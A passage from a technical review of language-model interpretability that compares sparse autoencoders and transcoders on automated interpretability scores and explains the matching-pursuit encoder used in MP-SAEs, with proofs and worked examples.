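- In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the latent really fires on them.
- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score measures how well the predictions track the real values.

Detection and fuzzing use 50 passages in which the latent fires and 50 in which it doesn't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores about 50 percent. SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, also scores a latent by the share of correct predictions, according to the formula in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025).

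These scores can be too high, because the passages without activations are usually chosen at random. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, report a latent whose description, "search" or its variants, got perfect detection and fuzzing scores. When they read the passages, they found several uses of these words on which the latent did not fire. Random passages seldom contain the word "search", so the scoring model was almost never tested on such cases.

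Testing on equal numbers of positive and negative passages can also hide how often the scoring model's flags would be wrong on ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 1,000, and the scoring model catches 90 percent of those passages but wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would score 90 percent on the balanced test, but in 1,000 passages of ordinary text it would flag about 101 and be right about one. Quirke and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because latents are inactive most of the time. On a balanced test set, however, F1 in this example is also 0.9, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

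Both problems affect SAEs as well as transcoders, so a difference between their scores can still be informative. But a high score is weak evidence that a latent is monosemantic, because it shows only that the description separates passages that activate the latent from random ones.

### Higher scores than SAEs on MLP outputs

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP outputs and skip transcoders for the same MLPs, using the same text and the TopK rule for both. On Pythia-160M they also trained plain transcoders. They scored about 500 latents per network by fuzzing and detection, and 50 by simulation, which takes more computing power. Fuzzing and detection scores are percentages.

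| Model | Active latents | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Simulation, SAE | Simulation, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 81.1 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
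| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Skip transcoders scored higher in every row and also raised the model's loss less. Swapping in an SAE raised the loss of Llama 3.2 1B by 1.50 percent, compared with 1.00 percent for a skip transcoder. On Pythia-410M, the increase was 0.49 percent for the SAE and 0.43 percent for the skip transcoder.

The linear path contributes little to the higher scores. With 32 active latents on Pythia-160M, a plain transcoder reached 85.4 percent on fuzzing and 78.7 percent on detection, close to the skip version and far above the SAE.

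Paulo and colleagues also tested the descriptions on weaker activations. As activations weakened, accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders than for SAEs, and the scoring model produced fewer false positives. This is their most direct evidence about monosemanticity, because a latent is most likely to respond to something unrelated when it activates weakly.

The gap may be smaller than the table suggests. On fuzzing, it shrinks from 11.8 points on Pythia-160M to 4.1 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested. The models also differ in family and dictionary width, so size may not be the cause, but the trend suggests the gap could be even smaller on much larger models.

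The Gemma SAEs also look badly trained. In the four layers that Paulo and colleagues report, the SAEs explained only 17 to 22 percent of the variance in the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explained 67 to 82 percent. An SAE this poor may well have worse latents than a good one. Poor training can't explain the whole result, though, because on Pythia-160M, SAEs and plain transcoders explained nearly the same share of variance, and the interpretability gap was larger than on Gemma.

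A third possibility is that transcoder features are more interpretable mainly because the encoder reads the MLP's input. As in the example of French and chess, only an encoder that reads the input can separate two causes with the same output. This would fit Dunefsky and colleagues' finding that transcoders tied with SAEs trained on MLP inputs. Paulo and colleagues didn't include such SAEs, so their data can't separate the effect of the encoder's input from the effect of the training target.

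On two other tests, sparse probing and feature absorption, they found no consistent difference between SAEs and transcoders.

### A near tie with better SAEs

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs and transcoders that others had trained. For layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, they used an SAE on the MLP's output and a transcoder from Gemma Scope, each with about 16,000 latents. The SAE explained 70 percent of the variance and the transcoder 64 percent, so the SAE was not a weak baseline. The automated interpretability scores were 0.782 for the SAE and 0.790 for the transcoder.

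A difference of 0.008 is negligible next to the spread of the scores. The two studies used different widths, activation functions and scoring set-ups, so their results don't establish that poor SAEs caused the lead on Gemma in the earlier study.

Ye and colleagues included two baselines for comparison. The MLP's own neurons, with only the ten most active kept for each token, scored 0.772. Units in a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, scored 0.679. The best method scored only 0.11 higher than the random transformer, so most of the score can be reached without any learned concepts.

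One of the authors also rated 50 latents from each method without knowing their origin:

| | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on MLP output | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |
| Neurons, top ten per token | 9 | 9 | 32 |

The transcoder had more latents with a recognisable pattern, 27 against 15. Almost all the difference came from surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. The three methods were about equal for concepts like sentiment or topic.

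In the rating by Dunefsky and colleagues, by contrast, the transcoder had fewer single-token latents than the SAE. The two ratings are compatible if surface patterns are most common in the MLP's input, where the token's identity is still easy to read, and least common in its output. This explanation is a guess, and the two ratings also used different models and layers. Raters found over three quarters of latents interpretable in one rating and about half or fewer in the other, so ratings by different people should not be compared directly.

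The SAE scored higher than the transcoder on two SAEBench tests of whether latents represent related properties separately. The first, RAVEL, edits latents to change one attribute of an entity, such as the continent Japan is in, and checks whether other attributes, such as its capital, stay the same. The SAE scored 0.985 for leaving other attributes unchanged, and the transcoder scored 0.940. But they scored only 0.002 and 0.010 for changing the intended attribute. An edit that does nothing also leaves other attributes unchanged, so the SAE's higher score means little. The second test removes one of two correlated properties, such as gender and profession. The SAE scored 0.170 and the transcoder 0.104, but Ye and colleagues found this test highly unstable.

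Training transcoders and SAEs in the same way may be the fairest way to compare them. *DifFRACT* describes such a comparison for the image generator FLUX.1 schnell, with the same architecture and training set-up for transcoders and for SAEs on MLP outputs. The comparison covers three depths in both the image and text streams. At equal L0, the transcoders' error was similar or slightly lower in all six cases. This supports the claim that transcoders lose no accuracy, but it does not measure interpretability.

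None of these studies compared transcoders with residual-stream SAEs, which researchers use to list everything a model represents at a layer. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because transcoders describe what an MLP does and these SAEs describe what the residual stream contains, and that difference alone could affect the scores. Two surveys, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), recommend transcoders for studying what MLPs do, and the first adds that SAEs often suffice for the residual stream. This advice is about what the latents describe and doesn't imply that either kind is easier to interpret.

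### Counting latents or counting firings

An average over latents treats one that fires once in a million tokens the same as one that fires on every second token. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and fires on a fraction $f_i$ of tokens, there are two natural averages over $n$ latents:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i , \qquad \bar{s}_f = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i} .$$

Suppose 99 latents score 0.9 and each fires on one token in 1,000, while one latent scores 0.5 and fires on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.90, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.57, because most of the firings come from the low-scoring latent.

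Quirke and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make skip transcoders more monosemantic. They had noticed that latents often respond to a single concept when strongly active but to a mix of concepts when weakly active. One latent fired on Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range, but on many other kinds of text below that. So they trained binary skip transcoders, in which every active latent has the value 1 and none can fire weakly.

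On SmolLM2-135M, the binary version matched or beat the ordinary one on the plain average of fuzzing scores, but it was often worse when the average was weighted by frequency. Some binary latents were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no ordinary latent in the same layer fired on more than 10 percent. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once carried by weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents, and that some polysemanticity can't be removed at all, though they say they can't prove it. In a single run on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, however, the binary version scored higher on both averages, with a weighted fuzzing score of 0.80 against 0.66 for the ordinary version.

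The same effect may not explain the high scores of skip transcoders. Their linear path is active on every token, and no interpretability score covers it, so it could hide information that is hard to describe. But plain transcoders have no such path and scored almost as high on Pythia-160M. Paulo and colleagues don't report scores weighted by frequency, but they found fewer very frequent latents in transcoders than in SAEs, so weighting might widen the gap between transcoder and SAE scores.

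Whether a study averages over latents or over firings also affects which latents it mostly describes. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder row and output direction both closely match those of one MLP neuron. In a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9 percent of the dictionary but produced 63.8 percent of the firings. A random sample of latents would therefore contain few neuron features. Ye and colleagues counted latents rather than firings, which helps explain why they found close matches to a neuron's output direction for only 3.2 percent of transcoder latents.

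The remaining latents are less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 256,000 latents each that differed only in their random starting weights. About 20,400 latents appeared in both, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. With JumpReLU instead of TopK, about 67,000 latents appeared in both, most of them not neuron features, so the instability depends partly on the training method. A latent that appears in only one of two runs may have a clear description, but it is doubtful that the latent describes the model.

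Although many of a transcoder's firings come from copies of neurons, part of what it adds seems to be a stricter threshold. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that the researchers studied most closely, a feature that copied a neuron typically fired about a third as often as the neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. The researchers also gave a language model ten passages for each of two units and asked it to assign another passage to the right unit. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range.

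Transcoders also have latents for some specific concepts that no single neuron represents. For 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers found the latent that best predicted each phrase and checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the phrase. It did in 75.6 percent of cases for a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, but almost never for the model's neurons. They did not study SAEs on MLP outputs in as much depth, but they think such SAEs may copy fewer neurons.

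### A test against known units

In an ordinary model, no one knows what the true units are, so a well-described latent may still be an artefact of the method. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina avoided this problem in *Sparse Transformer* by training a language model with known units. It has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active ones for each token:

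$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x)\big), \qquad K = 8 .$$

Neuron $i$'s key $k_i$ is its row of $V_{\text{in}}$, and its value $v_i$ is its column of $V_{\text{out}}$. The MLP's output is therefore a weighted sum of at most eight value vectors, the kind of sum that SAEs and transcoders are meant to recover.

The test would be weak evidence about interpretability if these neurons were polysemantic. On an automated interpretability test with 100 neurons, they scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with about the same prediction loss and 0.667 for neurons in an ordinary model of the same width. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific pattern for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the lesson at the end of a story.

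They then trained an SAE on the output of the layer-2 MLP and a transcoder from its input to its output. Both had 8,192 latents and $K = 8$, the same as the MLP itself. To compare the learned directions $r_j$ with the true vectors $u_i$, they used the mean-max cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(U, R) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j) .$$

The score is the average similarity between each true vector and the learned direction most similar to it. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, because some direction will be fairly close to any vector by chance.

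The transcoder's output directions scored 0.709 against the true value vectors, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's atoms. The normalised prediction error was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the SAE. The transcoder's encoder rows were less accurate than its output directions, with a similarity of 0.564 to the true keys.

A score of 0.709 is still far from a perfect match. The score would be almost the same, $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, if every learned direction lay halfway between two perpendicular value vectors, with each latent merging two neurons. A mixture of nearly exact matches and poor ones could also average 0.709. The measure also doesn't penalise learned directions that match nothing. Korznikov and colleagues did not run the interpretability test on the SAE or transcoder latents. They showed that the transcoder came closer to interpretable units, so its own latents are likely,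 but not certain, to be more interpretable.

An obvious objection is that the transcoder has the same form as the MLP. With the MLP's own weights it would make no error at all, so perhaps the test was rigged in its favour. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the test also suits the SAE, because every output really is a sparse sum of atoms from a dictionary of the right size. They also repeated the experiment with sparsity rules that differ from the MLP's, using three random seeds for each:

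| Sparsity rule | Error, SAE | Error, transcoder | Similarity to true values, SAE | Similarity to true values, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $K = 8$ | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, $K = 4$ | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, $K = 16$ | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, $K = 8$ | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, $K = 8$ | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

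The transcoder did better in every run, so its lead doesn't depend on matching the MLP's sparsity rule exactly. But the transcoder and the MLP still share much of their form. In every run, a true unit is a ReLU applied to one direction of the MLP's input, which is also what a transcoder latent computes, and the dictionary has exactly as many latents as the MLP has neurons. Neurons in Gemma and Llama models instead multiply two values, each computed from its own direction of the input. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that strongly active neurons of this kind respond roughly to a single direction, so this difference may matter less than it seems.

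Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. They don't report training SAEs or transcoders on the dense MLP. That would have been a harder test because the dense MLP, like a real model with superposition, doesn't have the transcoder's form, though the original units are still known.

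Their reply on the SAE's behalf also overlooks its encoder. The right atoms are available to the SAE, but its encoder must identify the eight that are present in one parallel step. A single threshold is certain to succeed only if no two atoms overlap by more than $1/15 \approx 0.067$. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap among 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions is at least 0.062, so even an ideal dictionary would barely meet this condition, and nothing in the language model's training pushes its value vectors towards such low overlap. The transcoder avoids this difficulty because it receives the same input as the MLP, which also selects its neurons in one parallel step. Some of the SAE's deficit may therefore come from its encoder rather than its target. An SAE trained on the same outputs that selected its latents one at a time would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment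 didn't include one.

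## How matching pursuit encodes an activation

Matching pursuit builds a sparse code one atom at a time. It finds the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains, called the residual (unrelated to the residual stream). An MP-SAE replaces the standard SAE's one-step encoder with this procedure.

Matching pursuit is much older than SAEs. Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced it as a way to write any signal as a weighted sum of waveforms, or atoms, from a redundant dictionary, which has more atoms than it needs and so offers many ways to build the same signal. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, point out that finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method always solves the problem quickly. There are more than $10^{29}$ ways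 to choose just 10 atoms out of 4,096. Matching pursuit instead chooses them one at a time, scoring all 4,096 atoms at each of ten steps and taking the best, which is fast but can miss the best set.

### The classical algorithm

Let $x$ be the signal and let the atoms $d_1, \dots, d_p$ all have length one. The algorithm starts with the residual $r_0 = x$ and every coefficient at zero. Step $t$ then goes as follows:

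1. Compute the score $d_j \cdot r_{t-1}$ of every atom.
2. Choose the atom $d_{j_t}$ whose score has the largest absolute value.
3. Add that score, $z_t = d_{j_t} \cdot r_{t-1}$, to the atom's coefficient.
4. Subtract the contribution, so that $r_t = r_{t-1} - z_t\, d_{j_t}$.
5. Stop if the residual is small enough, or go back to line 1.

The score determines which atom matching pursuit selects. It is also the best coefficient for that atom, because no other multiple of $d_{j_t}$ would leave a shorter residual.

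*Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad, 1993) includes a looser version of line 2 in its statement of the algorithm. This version accepts any atom whose score is at least a fixed fraction of the largest score, so the search can end early.

### Orthogonality to the last atom

After each step, the new residual is perpendicular to the atom that the algorithm has just chosen. Writing $d$ for that atom, the proof takes two lines:

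$$d \cdot r_t = d \cdot \big(r_{t-1} - (d \cdot r_{t-1})\, d\big)$$
$$= d \cdot r_{t-1} - (d \cdot r_{t-1})(d \cdot d) = 0, \quad \text{since } d \cdot d = 1 .$$

The old residual is therefore the sum of two perpendicular pieces, $r_t$ and $z_t d$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|r_{t-1}\|^2 = \|r_t\|^2 + z_t^2 .$$

Each step reduces the squared error by the square of the coefficient, so the error never rises. The atom with the largest absolute score therefore reduces the error most, which is why line 2 selects it.

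The proof assumes that atoms have length exactly one. In its experiments on vision models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* required only a length of at most one. If an atom has length $\nu$, the residual keeps a fraction $1 - \nu^2$ of its dot product with that atom, and the squared error falls by $(2 - \nu^2)\, z_t^2$. The error therefore never rises, but the residual may be only close to perpendicular to the atom.

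The result also covers only the latest atom. Suppose the algorithm chooses $a$ and then $b$. After the first step the residual is perpendicular to $a$, but the second step subtracts a multiple of $b$, which leaves

$$a \cdot r_2 = -z_2\, (a \cdot b) .$$

If $a$ and $b$ overlap, subtracting the component along $b$ puts part of $a$'s direction back into the residual. MathWorks gives a two-dimensional example. The first atom lies along one diagonal, so the residual lies along the other. The next atom is horizontal, and subtracting the component along it leaves a vertical residual, which is no longer perpendicular to the first atom.

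Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) fixes this by using least squares to re-fit the coefficients of all the atoms chosen so far each time it adds one. It chooses atoms in the same way as ordinary matching pursuit. After each re-fit, the residual is perpendicular to all the chosen atoms, and the reconstruction is the best those atoms allow. With a dictionary of $M$ atoms, OMP finishes in at most $M$ steps, whereas ordinary matching pursuit may never finish.

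Pati and colleagues compared the two methods with a dictionary of 351 wavelets, which are short wave-like signals. Which method needed less computation depended on the signal. On one test signal, OMP needed far fewer steps but three to eight times as much computation to reach a given error. On another signal, an exact sum of three atoms, OMP finished in three steps, and ordinary matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation.

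### The MP-SAE encoder

An MP-SAE runs ordinary matching pursuit, without the re-fitting, on an activation $x$. It starts from $r_0 = x - b_{\text{pre}}$, where $b_{\text{pre}}$ is the same kind of learned offset that a standard SAE subtracts, and takes $T$ steps. The code $z$ collects the coefficients, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{pre}}$. At most $T$ latents are active. There can be fewer because the algorithm may select the same atom twice and add the two coefficients.

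Because the weights are tied and there are no thresholds to learn, the dictionary $D$ and the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ are the only parameters.

Costa and colleagues train the model by unrolling the algorithm. They treat its $T$ steps as $T$ network layers with shared weights, so gradients from the reconstruction error can pass back through the steps to the atoms. The vision experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical* used plain squared error as the loss. A sparsity penalty is unnecessary because $T$ already limits the number of active latents.

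During training, a slight change to an unselected atom normally doesn't get it selected, so an atom that is never selected gets no gradient and stays useless. In the vision experiments, the researchers therefore added a bonus of $10^{-5}$ to the score of any latent that had not fired in a batch.

Costa and colleagues also depart from the 1993 algorithm by choosing the atom with the largest score, not the largest absolute score. From the second step on, the best score is at least zero, because the atom chosen in the previous step scores exactly zero, so every coefficient after the first is zero or positive. The first can be negative only if all atoms point away from the activation. This rule helps interpretation, since a latent that could go negative might stand for both a concept and its opposite. But the rule also weakens the guarantee of convergence.

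### Two worked examples

The first example gives coordinates to the opening section's case of two overlapping atoms and a third that is perpendicular to both. The dictionary is

$$p_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad p_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0), \quad c = (0, 0, 1) .$$

Let $p_1$ stand for "mammal", $p_2$ for "bird" and $c$ for "dog". The activation is $x = 2p_1 + 0.5c = (2, 0, 0.5)$, a mammal that is a dog. Matching pursuit takes two steps:

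| Step | Residual before the step | Score of $p_1$ | Score of $p_2$ | Score of $c$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2, 0, 0.5)$ | 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | $p_1$ |
| 2 | $(0, 0, 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $c$ |

The code is $2p_1 + 0.5c$, which is exactly right, because subtracting "mammal" also removes the false score of "bird".

A tied TopK encoder with $k = 2$ uses only the scores in the first row. It keeps "mammal" and "bird" and drops "dog". Its reconstruction is

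$$2p_1 + 1.6p_2 = (3.28, 0.96, 0) ,$$

with a squared error of 2.81, when the squared length of $x$ itself is 4.25. Better coefficients would remove most of this error, but $p_1$ and $p_2$ have nothing in the third coordinate, so an error of at least 0.25 would remain.

Now take three atoms in the plane,

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0.8, 0.6), \quad d_3 = (0, 1) ,$$

and the activation $x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.8, 0.6)$. Here the two overlapping atoms are both present.

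| Step | Residual before the step | Score of $d_1$ | Score of $d_2$ | Score of $d_3$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(2.8, 0.6)$ | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 | $d_1$ |
| 2 | $(0, 0.6)$ | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 | $d_3$ |

Matching pursuit rebuilds the activation perfectly, as $2.8d_1 + 0.6d_3$, but it uses $d_3$, which was not in the activation, and leaves out $d_2$. The first step gave $d_1$ a coefficient of 2.8 instead of 2 because it included the part of $d_2$ that lies along $d_1$. The remainder of $d_2$ then matched $d_3$ better than it matched $d_2$ itself. OMP would produce the same code, since it would choose the same two atoms and refitting their coefficients would not change them.

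TopK does the opposite. It keeps $d_1$ and $d_2$, the true pair, but rebuilds the activation as

$$2.8d_1 + 2.6d_2 = (4.88, 1.56) .$$

The squared error is 5.25, or 64 percent of the activation's squared length. TopK counts the shared part twice, once for each atom.

A trained TopK SAE would do better than this, because training can partly correct its coefficients. If it learned encoder rows 0.56 times as long as the atoms, the error on this activation would fall to about 1 percent. But the coefficients would then be about 1.56 and 1.45 instead of 2 and 1, and any atom that fired without an overlapping neighbour would come out too weak. Untied rows could give the exact coefficients. The rows $(1, -4/3)$ and $(0, 5/3)$ return 2 and 1 here, but the second would also give $d_2$ a score of 5/3 whenever $d_3$ was present alone at strength 1.

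The second example is a little unfair to matching pursuit. In a plane, any two atoms that point in different directions can rebuild every activation. Both codes are therefore exact and equally sparse, and the activation doesn't show which one is true. TopK selects the right pair because it favours atoms that overlap the strongest one, and the same bias made it select the bird atom in the first example.

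Matching pursuit can also choose the wrong atoms when only one exact code with two atoms exists. Let $e_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ be two concepts, and let the dictionary also contain $g = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, 1)$, which lies close to their combination. On $x = e_1 + e_2$, the scores of $e_1$ and $e_2$ are 1 and that of $g$ is 4/3, so matching pursuit chooses $g$. The second step gives $e_1$ or $e_2$ a coefficient of only 1/9. After two steps, the latent for the combination encodes nearly the whole activation, whereas the exact code uses one latent for each concept. TopK would also choose $g$ first, so neither selection rule prevents this error when the dictionary has learned merged concepts.

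### When a latent fires

A standard SAE scores each latent once, but an MP-SAE's scores change as the encoder runs. In the mammal example, "bird" had a score of 1.6 on the activation and did not fire. On an activation equal to $p_2$ alone, "bird" would score only 1 but would fire, so no threshold on the original score can reproduce both results.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents this as an advantage. Each step is a linear projection of the residual, but the residual depends nonlinearly on the activation, so later steps can extract features that no single linear map could. The paper suggests this might explain some of the "dark matter" of SAEs, the part of activations they persistently fail to reconstruct.

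Matching pursuit is the kind of encoder that Bricken and colleagues worried might be "too strong". It also makes circuit analysis harder. Researchers can read the connections between transcoder latents from the weights, but the value of an MP-SAE latent depends on which atoms the encoder chose before it. Its connections would therefore hold only for activations that lead to the same choices.

### Conditional orthogonality

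The mammal example works because its overlaps follow a pattern. "Mammal" and "bird" overlap, but "dog", one level further down, is perpendicular to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* calls this pattern conditional orthogonality, in a definition adapted from work by Park and colleagues on how language models represent categories. Give each concept $i$ a level $\ell(i)$ in a hierarchy. The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

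$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j) .$$

Concepts on the same level may overlap by any amount, which the near-orthogonality behind standard SAEs rules out.

Park and colleagues found that parent and child concepts in a hierarchy tend to lie in perpendicular subspaces, while concepts on the same level often overlap. Interference gives a reason to expect this pattern. Concepts that never occur together, as is often true of siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", can share a direction with little interference, because neither is present to distort the reading of the other. But a parent is present whenever its child is, so if "dog" overlapped with "mammal", every occurrence of "dog" would distort the model's reading of how strongly "mammal" was present.

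If a dictionary has this structure and an activation contains one concept from each level, matching pursuit recovers the code exactly. Write the activation as $x = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell d_\ell$, with one atom $d_\ell$ per level and every strength $\alpha_\ell$ positive. Atoms on other levels contribute nothing to a score, so an atom $a$ on level $\ell$ scores

$$a \cdot x = \alpha_\ell\, (a \cdot d_\ell) .$$

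This is less than $\alpha_\ell$ unless $a$ is $d_\ell$ itself. The highest-scoring atom in the dictionary therefore represents a concept that is present, and its score equals that concept's true strength. Subtracting the concept's contribution leaves a sum of the same form with one term fewer, so the argument repeats until nothing is left. The argument holds even if two atoms on one level have a dot product of 0.99. A tied TopK encoder can choose a false sibling over a true child whenever the parent's strength times the overlap exceeds the child's strength, as in the mammal example, where these numbers were 1.6 and 0.5.

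The argument fails when two overlapping concepts on one level are present together, as $d_1$ and $d_2$ were in the second example. How well MP-SAEs work depends a great deal on how often this happens in real activations. A sentence can easily mention both a mammal and a bird, for example. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that the method may be poorly suited to concepts that are flat, entangled or categorical.

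The definition is also stricter than the hierarchy requires. Interference explains why "dog" should be perpendicular to its own ancestors, but not why it should be perpendicular to "poetry", which might be at the top of a different hierarchy and therefore on a different level.

An older result requires a weaker condition than conditional orthogonality. *MP in Block Quasi-Incoherent Dictionaries* (Peotta and Vandergheynst, 2003) divides a dictionary into blocks of atoms. Costa and colleagues cite later work by the same two researchers for the claim that matching pursuit can find the active components of a highly coherent dictionary, and converge exponentially, as long as strong overlaps occur only within small blocks. If you treat each level as a block, conditional orthogonality is the extreme case in which the overlap between blocks is zero.

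None of this proves that an MP-SAE will learn a conditionally orthogonal dictionary. The proof earlier in this section shows that the residual is perpendicular to the last atom. It doesn't show that the next atom is. In the second example, if $d_3$ were missing, the encoder would choose $d_2$ right after $d_1$, despite their overlap of 0.8. What does follow is a limit. If the next atom $d$ has cosine similarity $s$ to the residual, its overlap with the previous atom $d'$ satisfies

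$$(d \cdot d')^2 \le 1 - s^2 .$$

An atom that matches the residual with a cosine of 0.9 can overlap with the previous atom by at most 0.44. If the best match is only 0.2, as may happen in late steps, the limit rises to 0.98, which barely restricts the overlap.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports experiments in which residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the atoms chosen so far, and the atoms chosen for one activation overlapped less with each other than atoms in the dictionary as a whole.

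### Convergence

Mallat and Zhang proved that the reconstruction converges to the part of the signal that the dictionary can represent. In a space with a fixed number of dimensions, the error shrinks exponentially. If some atom always has a cosine of at least $s$ with the residual, in absolute value, then the equation for the squared error gives

$$\|r_t\|^2 \le (1 - s^2)^t\, \|r_0\|^2 .$$

Convergence can still be slow. If $d_3$ is removed from the dictionary in the second example, the classical algorithm gives $d_1$ a coefficient of 2.8, gives $d_2$ a coefficient of 0.36, then subtracts 0.288 from the coefficient of $d_1$, and so on. Each step after the first multiplies the length of the residual by 0.8, the overlap of the two atoms. The coefficients approach the true values of 2 and 1 but never reach them, while OMP reaches them in two steps.

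The MP-SAE encoder would never fully reconstruct this activation. After its second step, the score of $d_1$ is $-0.288$ and that of $d_2$ is zero. The encoder takes the largest signed score, so it chooses $d_2$ with a coefficient of zero, and every later step does the same. The code stays at $2.8d_1 + 0.36d_2$, with nearly 3 percent of the squared length unexplained. Costa and colleagues cite Mallat and Zhang's theorem as a guarantee for MP-SAE, but the theorem covers the rule that uses absolute values. The signed rule can stall like this only if no atom has a positive dot product with the residual. That is unlikely when the dictionary has many times more atoms than the activation has dimensions and the atoms point in all directions, so the missing guarantee probably matters little in practice.

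For very large spaces, where the number of dimensions gives no useful bound, mathematicians study the worst case over all dictionaries. For signals that the dictionary can build with coefficients of limited total size, OMP's error after $n$ steps falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit* (2023) shows that ordinary matching pursuit is strictly slower in the worst case. We can infer little from this about an MP-SAE, because it takes a limited number of steps and uses a dictionary trained on its data.

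Late steps may be less meaningful than early ones, even when they reduce the error. Davis and colleagues describe matching pursuits as chaotic maps, meaning that tiny differences between two signals can lead to different choices of atom in later steps. They also describe the residuals as settling into generic noise with respect to the dictionary. Some atom will still match this noise slightly by chance. If that match has a cosine of 0.24, the chance level in the earlier test against known units, the step would remove about 6 percent of the remaining squared error without finding any concept.

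### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to take a fixed number of steps, which gives every activation about the same number of latents. The encoder can instead stop when the residual is short enough, so that simple activations get fewer latents than complicated ones. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used this rule in its tests on artificial data, where concepts had strengths of around 1.5 and the encoder stopped once the residual's length fell below 0.05. The encoder also stopped if the set of active latents no longer changed, which prevents an endless loop when it stalls. Pati and colleagues stop OMP when the best score falls below a threshold, since no remaining atom then explains much of the residual.

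You can also change the number of steps after training. The first five steps are the same whether the encoder takes ten or fifty, and extra steps never increase the error. With TopK, increasing $k$ can increase the error. In the mammal example, TopK's squared error is 0.25 with $k = 1$, 2.81 with $k = 2$ and 2.56 with $k = 3$, because it adds "bird" at full strength and doesn't adjust the other coefficients to compensate. Training at a particular $k$ can adapt the coefficients to that $k$, but those coefficients may not suit a different $k$.

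### Cost

This flexibility requires more computation. Scoring $p$ atoms against a residual of length $m$ takes $pm$ multiplications, the same as the whole encoding step of a standard SAE. With 4,096 latents and 512 dimensions, this is about 2.1 million multiplications per step. Running $T$ steps therefore takes about as much computation as $T$ standard encodings. In a small language-model experiment in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, the MP-SAE used 100 latents per token, so encoding one token took about as much computation as encoding 100 tokens with a standard SAE. A computer can process many tokens in parallel, but the steps for each token have to run in order because each step needs the residual from the previous one.

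There is a way to make the steps cheaper. After the encoder chooses atom $j$, every other score changes by a known amount:

$$d_i \cdot r_t = d_i \cdot r_{t-1} - z_t\, (d_i \cdot d_j) .$$

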